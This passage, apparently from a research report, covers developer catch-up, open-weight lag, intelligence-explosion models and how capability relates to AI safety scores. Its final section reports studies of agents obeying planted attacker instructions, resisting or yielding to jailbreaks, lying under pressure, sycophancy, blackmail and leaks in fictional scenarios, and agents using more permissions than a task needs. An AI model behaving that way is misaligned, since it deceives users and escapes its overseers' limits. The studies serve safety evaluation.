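They also doubted that the argument would hold if developers changed how they train models. It depends on models learning from a fixed body of human text, which leaves them less and less to learn. RL and synthetic data can teach skills that are not in that text. Even a tiny gap in loss may also matter in a contest, because an opponent can look for situations that the weaker model handles badly.

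### Which metrics converge

A later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, qualifies this argument. Its five authors include all three from the original paper, so it is more a refinement than an outside rebuttal. It keeps the two developers with different growth rates and examines on which performance metrics the gap between them disappears in the long run. It calls a metric "meek" if the gap always disappears on it, and "mighty" otherwise.

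Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so if two developers' scores keep rising with compute towards the same limit, the gap between them must eventually shrink towards zero, though it may widen for many years first. The same applies to any other metric with an upper limit.

A metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the two developers' compute grows by factors of a and b each year, with b larger. The difference between the logarithms of their compute increases every year, but the ratio of those logarithms settles at ln b / ln a. Because this ratio becomes constant, taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference. With the growth factors above, that difference is ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9), or about 0.66. Under mild conditions on its shape, any metric that grows faster than this double logarithm leaves the frontier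 developer with a permanent lead. Very few commonly used measures grow so slowly without having a limit.

The same capability can often be measured either way. Suppose a model must get ten tokens in a row right to answer a question, and its chance of getting each one right is e^(−reducible loss). Using the table's figures, the meek model answers 36% of questions correctly after 10 years and the frontier model 87%. After 20 years, they answer 88% and 99.8%, so the gap has fallen from 51 points to 11. But the meek model makes about five times as many errors as the frontier model after 10 years and about 50 times as many after 20. Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, with 99.9% counting as three, and on that scale the frontier model's lead keeps growing.

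Small differences in error rate also lead to large differences in the length of task a model can finish. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If a task consists of independent steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. A model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693, so it can finish tasks about ten times as long.

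In chess, a player's win rate has a limit, but its underlying strength may not. Engines continue to improve with more compute, yet an engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Weaker engines have therefore caught up if the goal is to beat human players, but not if the goal is to beat the best engine.

A developer can have a lead in compute without its compute growing faster, so the two need to be distinguished. The third column below follows *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The last column applies the same formulas to developers that start with different amounts of compute but increase it at the same rate.

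| Metric | Relation to compute | Long-run gap if the leader's compute grows faster | Long-run gap if only the starting compute differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, benchmark accuracy, win rate | Approaches a limit | Disappears | Disappears |
| Rating in games, number of nines | Rises with the logarithm | Grows | Stays constant |
| Time horizon, playing strength | Rises as a power | Grows | Grows |

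In the middle row, a fourfold head start gives a lead in points that never changes. In the bottom row, the ratio stays constant but the absolute difference grows, as it did for developers A and B when their compute grew at the same rate.

In principle, LM Arena ratings belong in the middle row because they are logarithms of playing strength. A ceiling on scores therefore cannot explain the crowding that Raman and colleagues found, although it could on an ordinary benchmark. Something like a ceiling could still arise if voters can no longer tell which of two strong answers is better.

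The right metric depends on the purpose. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that a dangerous capability may do most of its harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, in which case it matters that lagging developers will reach that threshold too. If only the best performer is rewarded, a developer with a tiny lead can take the whole reward, even on a metric where the gap is disappearing.

### How far open-weight models lag

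Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide the longest-running comparison between leaders and followers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap averaged about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the gap at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

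The change in the open-weight lag from three months to four is smaller than the effect of how Epoch AI defines catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher than the leading one in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher would have raised the lag from four months to six. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

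Other estimates vary more. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how many months open-weight models took to pass each score after a closed model first did. The lag was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train on. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had since grown on both kinds of benchmark. The researchers warn that outside companies hosting the open-weight models may have run them slightly worse than intended, which would exaggerate the lag, especially on private tests.

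*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes a similar low point in the lag on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but R1 came four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which the lag was about seven months.

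*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter lag, as of 17 June 2026. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still 9 points behind the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

Dating each lag by the closed model's release makes recent lags look too short. If a closed model came out two months ago, researchers can include only the scores that open-weight models have already matched, so every lag they record for it is under two months. *How far behind are open models* avoids this by dating each lag by the release of the open-weight model that ended it. The result measures how long the gaps that open-weight models recently closed had lasted, and does not predict how long today's gaps will last.

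### Why a constant lag is neither catch-up nor divergence

If followers repeat the leader's path with a fixed delay, the gap in score is the leader's progress during that delay:

gap in score ≈ lag × leader's rate of progress

Suppose followers lag the leader by four months and both gain 15 points a year. The gap then stays at 5 points, and starting lower doesn't predict a larger or smaller gain. If the leader speeds up to 30 points a year and the lag is still four months, the gap doubles to 10 points. The gap shrinks if the leader slows down, even if the followers are no faster at copying.

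The gap between developers also depends on the scale used to measure it. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so with a constant lag, the ratio between the leader's time horizon and the follower's stays the same while the difference in hours grows. On a benchmark that both developers eventually saturate, the same lag ends with no gap in scores. A lag in months therefore shows how soon a given capability will spread, but determining whether developers are converging also requires the leader's speed and a stated scale.

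The lag also compares two frontiers rather than tracking particular developers, so it doesn't account for where each developer started. The best open-weight model has come from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others at different times, so the lag could stay steady while some developers catch up and others drop out.

The record suggests that open-weight developers, unlike the meek developers in the theory, do not have fixed budgets. If they did, their lag would grow by nearly six months every year. On Epoch AI's index it has grown much more slowly, although results on private benchmarks allow for a faster increase. Open-weight developers have also increased their compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about seven times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023.

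Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Followers can apparently reach an old frontier with much less compute than the leader used. But Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train any models that a follower distilled.

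## Whether more capable AI makes AI progress faster

A developer that is behind can copy the leader, but the leader has to find new improvements. AI systems now do part of the work of finding them. If more capable systems do this work better, each gain in capability helps produce the next, and progress could speed up even without more researchers or chips. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so later ones take more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

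### How research produces ideas

Economists compare the two effects with an equation for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

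growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The model in Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so the amount of research determines the growth rate and the starting level of technology has no effect on it. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones argued that β is positive. If so, a higher level of technology slows growth unless research increases, and long-run growth equals λ/β times the growth rate of research.

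Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and technology is growing by 2% a year when a country doubles its number of researchers. Growth rises to 4% in both models and stays there in Romer's, but in Jones's it falls back to 2% by the time technology has quadrupled, and then keeps falling. To keep growth steady at 2% in Jones's model, the number of researchers would have to grow by 1% every year.

Jones tested the two models against American history. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s. In Romer's model, productivity growth should have risen fivefold too, but it did not rise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found ideas getting harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

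### When AI does the research

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability. If AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, better algorithms let those chips do more research. In the simplest case, research input L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

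If λ is larger than β, A's growth rate rises as A increases. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time A quadruples, and each doubling of A takes 71% as long as the previous one. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time, which is the mathematical form of an "intelligence explosion", so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the acceleration.

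With β at 1.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples, so growth keeps slowing even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion in this model, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one.

### An 18-month scenario

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on international agreements to pause AI development, uses a similar equation for the pace of capability:

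pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is a capability index that runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. K is the developer's compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is how productive a given amount of research is at capability F. Gan sets the exponent ε to 1/2, so quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of capability progress. The model also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research is ten times as productive at the top of the index as at the bottom.

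The full path takes 18 months. The first half of the index takes about 15 and the second half about 3. Applying the equation with one or both sources of acceleration removed, from the same starting pace, gives very different results:

| Research productivity | Compute | Full path, months | Second half, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | Doubles every six months | 18 | 3 |
| Constant | Doubles every six months | 30 | 9 |
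| Rises tenfold | Constant | 32 | 8 |
| Constant | Constant | 81 | 40 |

Growing compute makes the second half of the path much faster than the first even without feedback from AI to research, so acceleration alone would not be evidence of feedback. The length of the path also depends heavily on the size of the feedback. It would take 23 months if productivity rose threefold instead of tenfold, and 12 months if it rose a hundredfold.

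These numbers are assumed, not measured. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose θ, the constant in φ(F), to reproduce it. The tenfold rise and the value of ε are also assumptions. Gan presents the results as illustrative and repeats the main ones with a 36-month path.

The equation also shows how feedback can affect a lead. Suppose a second developer starts six months behind, has the same compute and copies nothing. The gap on the index is 0.06 at first. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.61, so the gap has grown to 0.39, yet the follower reaches 1 only 1.7 months later. The follower passes each capability level later than the leader did, and therefore with more compute. The leader pulls away on the index while its lead in months shrinks. (In Gan's own model the follower also copies the leader.)

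### A steady index and a rising share of AI work

One can repeat Jones's test for AI by comparing AI's contribution to research with the rate of progress. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and about 14 a year between September 2024 and September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's AI system Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's September 2026 system card nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration.

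At face value, this resembles what Jones found. AI did far more of the research, but progress did not visibly speed up. Either AI's contribution was still small, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas offset it.

Leading 26% of the work is also a smaller contribution than it may appear. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. If all the work has to be done, and AI makes a quarter of it instantaneous while people take as long as before over the rest, research becomes only a third faster. This calculation leaves out AI's help with the rest, and more than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI. The measure is also new. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI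 to evaluate AI's work.

The index's steady rise is also weak evidence, partly because its units are arbitrary, so a rate that is constant on one scale can accelerate on another. Algorithmic efficiency has a clearer meaning and can be related to the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A rise of 15 points therefore corresponds to about ten times as much effective compute.

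Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year by one estimate. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year to the index, slightly more than it gained, so there is no sign that AI sped up progress further. But the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of training together. That range is wide enough that a substantial acceleration could go undetected.

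Six months is also too short to detect a moderate acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it contributes about 7 of the index's annual points. If AI made algorithmic progress 50% faster from February to August, the index would gain less than 2 extra points, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. New methods also take time to reach a released model. Algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast for the whole index to rise twice as fast, so a test for twofold acceleration could miss even a doubling of research output.

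Meanwhile, developers have been putting more into research. Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from nearly zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Steady progress from faster-growing inputs would suggest falling returns, as in Jones's data. But if growth in some other input slowed at the same time, AI may have kept the index from slowing.

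For these reasons, the trend in capability alone cannot show how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a ratio modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. The ratio compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. In this model, progress can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and it can be rapid without being self-amplifying.

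### Whether progress has begun to level off

The same data are also consistent with a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve is steepest on 6 June 2025, after which each month should add less than the month before. The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

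That comparison favours the sigmoid because METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, but the errors are measured in the time horizon itself, where the few longest values count most. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

Later models have not followed the fitted curve. This kind of sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so a steepest point in mid-2025 would mean a ceiling of a few hours. METR has since estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Ge and colleagues had said that they were only showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering a forecast of their own.

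Their explanation for the trend could still be right. They suggest that capability is the product of separate technologies, such as base models and reasoning, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. A succession of such technologies can look like one exponential trend as long as new ones keep arriving. In that case, a steady trend in the past doesn't guarantee the next breakthrough, and whether AI speeds progress depends on whether it helps find new technologies or only helps improve existing ones.

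### How strong the feedback is now

Instead of looking for acceleration in the trend, Cunningham and colleagues estimated each link in the feedback loop. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is λ/β from Jones's equation. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The effect of algorithms on capability is the 6.5 points mentioned earlier. The effect of capability on research productivity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

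Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point.

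At 9%, the three links multiply to about 0.56. Each 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This feedback would more than double the long-run effect of other inputs, but it could not sustain acceleration without them.

The estimate may be too high because it relies on staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think such judgments are very likely to be exaggerated. Labour is also only one input to research, so doubling its productivity less than doubles research output. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to 4% per point.

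Feedback may also be closer to the threshold than these numbers imply. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as the highest estimate they list implies, and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to 7%. The conclusion that feedback is too weak could therefore change even within the range of published estimates.

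A METR (2026) note by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback could also produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the compute needed for that part fell to zero, overall efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, in response to observations that AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If the model is right, measurements made soon after agents start work on a problem will overstate what they can contribute later.

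METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far.

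### Compute as a bottleneck

AI can supply more researchers, but researchers also need compute for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. This elasticity is high if careful thought can replace experiments and zero if every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

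Suppose compute stays constant while the number of researchers grows a hundredfold, and the formula gives the two inputs equal weight. If σ is 2, total research effort grows 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers could never raise it above twice its starting level.

Whitfill and Wu assumed an AI that could fully replace human researchers and worked out when progress would become explosive with a fixed stock of chips. In the notation of Jones's equation, the conditions are:

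| Compute and researchers | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Intermediate (σ = 1) | λ × (researchers' share of research effort) > β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

If the last condition held, ideas would become easier to find as technology advances, and human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so whether better software alone could cause an explosion depends largely on whether σ is above 1.

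They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If compute can replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

But frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment required more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

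The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and many of the wages and computing costs are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The regression uses logarithms, so a constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but a ratio that changed over time would.

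Compute may also limit progress if the best new methods work only in large training runs, as the research on scale-dependent algorithms suggests. AI researchers might then discover methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

### Tasks that only people can do

Human work can also be the bottleneck. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. If people must do 10% of the work and every task is essential, even infinitely productive AI can make research at most ten times as fast. Doubling that limit requires reducing the human share to 5%.

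*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the effects of efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency lets the same compute do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's example, efficiency speeds up progress only until the human tasks hold research back, after which only greater capability can speed it up further. The model leaves out compute shortages, so it describes when AI can replace human thought in research but not whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

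AI research still seems to need people to choose what to work on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, including work on models that train themselves. Nearly all the papers described systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people checking the results. The survey identifies the choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people involved, partly because it is hard to verify whether a direction was good.

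Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat production as a set of essential tasks, so the slowest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster.

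They then simulated a future in which automation and new ideas each produce more of the other. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. In both versions, more automation speeds later growth, and growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated.

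These results do not apply directly to AI research, which may have fewer tasks that are hard to automate than the economy as a whole. They are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each year, a measurement they describe as heroic.

Very large numbers of AI researchers might also get in each other's way. Standard models assume a constant λ, meaning that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because research has to be split into useful tasks that can be done at the same time. According to the essay, automated research should still produce a technological explosion, though possibly a later one.

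### Feedback through chips and revenue

More capable AI can help design chips, and the revenue it earns can pay for more of them, whereas the arguments about bottlenecks mostly hold the supply of chips constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, while higher output finances more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

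Two feedback loops can together make growth accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose a 1% higher level of software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and chip progress by 0.4%, and a 1% higher level of chip technology speeds up chip progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Alone, each sector's growth rate would fall as it advanced, because a 1% higher level would raise its pace of progress by only 0.7%. If both levels are 1% higher, both sectors progress 1.1% faster, so their growth rates rise.

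In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation spreads quickly enough.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments. They also draw on work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are not independent support for the simulation.

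The loops through chips and revenue avoid the limit of a fixed stock of compute, but they are slower than software improvements because companies have to build factories and data centres. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and growth, represents these delays as extra costs for expanding capacity quickly. It also applies Jones's approach to both hardware and software research, but leaves out data shortages.

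Much of the disagreement between the simulations comes from how they treat automation. Davidson and colleagues assume software research is already fully automated and simulate what follows. Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how long the tasks still done by humans will take to automate, and in their model those tasks delay the explosion by decades.

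## Starting conditions and later safety

A more capable model may be safer because it better understands what its users want, or more dangerous because it can do more harm. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how researchers measure safety. They usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests, is honest, is robust (keeps to its rules when someone tries to trick it) and stays within the scope its user has authorised. A model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, so a starting condition may predict some kinds of safety progress but not others.

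### Why a single safety score misleads

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent measures whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell records of unsafe agent actions from records of harmless ones.

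Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by failing at the tasks. The same model resisted only about a third of the planted instructions and recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless.

The R-Judge score has a different flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 53% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 and beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

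*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) treats the rate of safe robot plans as roughly the product of feasibility (the share of plans that would work) and the model's intention to be safe. If intention stays at 50% while feasibility rises from 40% to 80%, the rate of safe plans doubles from 20% to 40%. Among 18 open models, the rate of safe plans rose with model size 0.45 times as fast as feasibility did. Intention hardly changed, so the larger models produced more safe plans mainly because they were better planners.

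*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studied eight agents that operate phones and found a correlation of only 0.24 between general capability and a safety score meant to exclude failures caused by inability. But with eight agents, chance alone could easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7.

### Capability and safety scores across models

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether capability predicts safety scores. They combined 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one score that captured 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated this score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. In the table, higher safety scores are always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

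| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
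| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The choice of formula can create such a correlation. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is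 better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

The weaker correlations in the table are uncertain. Even with 26 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.39 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, and models from the same family are not independent. The results for stereotypes and jailbreaks are therefore compatible with no relationship.

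These correlations also compare capability and safety at the same date. They suggest that a more capable model will have a higher ETHICS score, but they do not show that models that start out more capable later improve more in safety.

TruthfulQA measures a model's factual accuracy, not its honesty under pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. It first puts models under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement, then asks the same models neutral questions to establish what they believe. It counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if the answer contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

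Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief cannot be counted as lying. Suppose a weak model has a consistent belief on 50% of the questions and lies on 50% of those, while a strong model has one on 90% and lies on 40% of those. The weak model then lies on 25% of all questions and the strong model on 36%. The strong model gets the lower honesty score, even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

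Later studies found that capability is a poor guide to safety, but they differ on the direction of the relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LM Arena ratings and their safety. Wang and colleagues found that capability correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation became −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks.

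Small samples make such results unstable. Wang and colleagues initially found a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and one R-Judge measure, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety than its capability does. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail and leak scenarios and 57% on jailbreaks. Some of these differences would arise by chance, since most developers contributed only a few models.

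### Changes within a model family

Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe answers in Google's Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 15.6% at 12 billion, then fell to 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models sometimes added an ethical warning but still supplied the harmful material.

Whether the larger or smaller model is more sycophantic can change between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, where higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. Pro started worse and improved more, which looks like catch-up, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern. The reversal does show that a larger model is not always more sycophantic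 than a smaller one from the same developer.

More capable models are not always safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

*FORTIS* (2026), which tested whether agents use only the permissions a task requires, reports a similar result. On one of its two tasks, models from five families failed on 45% to 67% of queries, and larger models failed in different ways but no less often overall.

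### The effort needed to make a larger model safe

Even if capable models are no safer by default, they might be easier to correct. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target:

effort = a × N^α

N is a proxy for capability, such as model size, and effort can be measured in safety training data or compute. If α is 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much effort, so safety training takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is above 1, it takes a growing share.

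Canale found no earlier study that had measured this relationship directly. He used published data on text classifiers to estimate an α of 0.60 for the compute needed to defend them against adversarial attacks. His own experiments, on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, gave an α of −0.05 for correcting false answers, 0.48 for risky stated dispositions and between 0.83 and 0.89 for sycophancy. The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to show whether α was above or below 1.

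The low figure for false answers partly reflects the models' starting error. Larger models had a much smaller advantage when each model had to achieve a given reduction in its own starting error than when all had to reach the same final error. Larger models may therefore seem easier to correct partly because they start closer to the target.

Results from small models may also be too optimistic. Suppose correcting two problems takes a total effort of 10 × N^0.5 + N^1.2. At N = 1, the first problem dominates and the combined exponent is about 0.56. At N = 1,000, the second dominates and the exponent is about 1.15. Extending a curve fitted to the small models would therefore underestimate the effort needed for larger ones.

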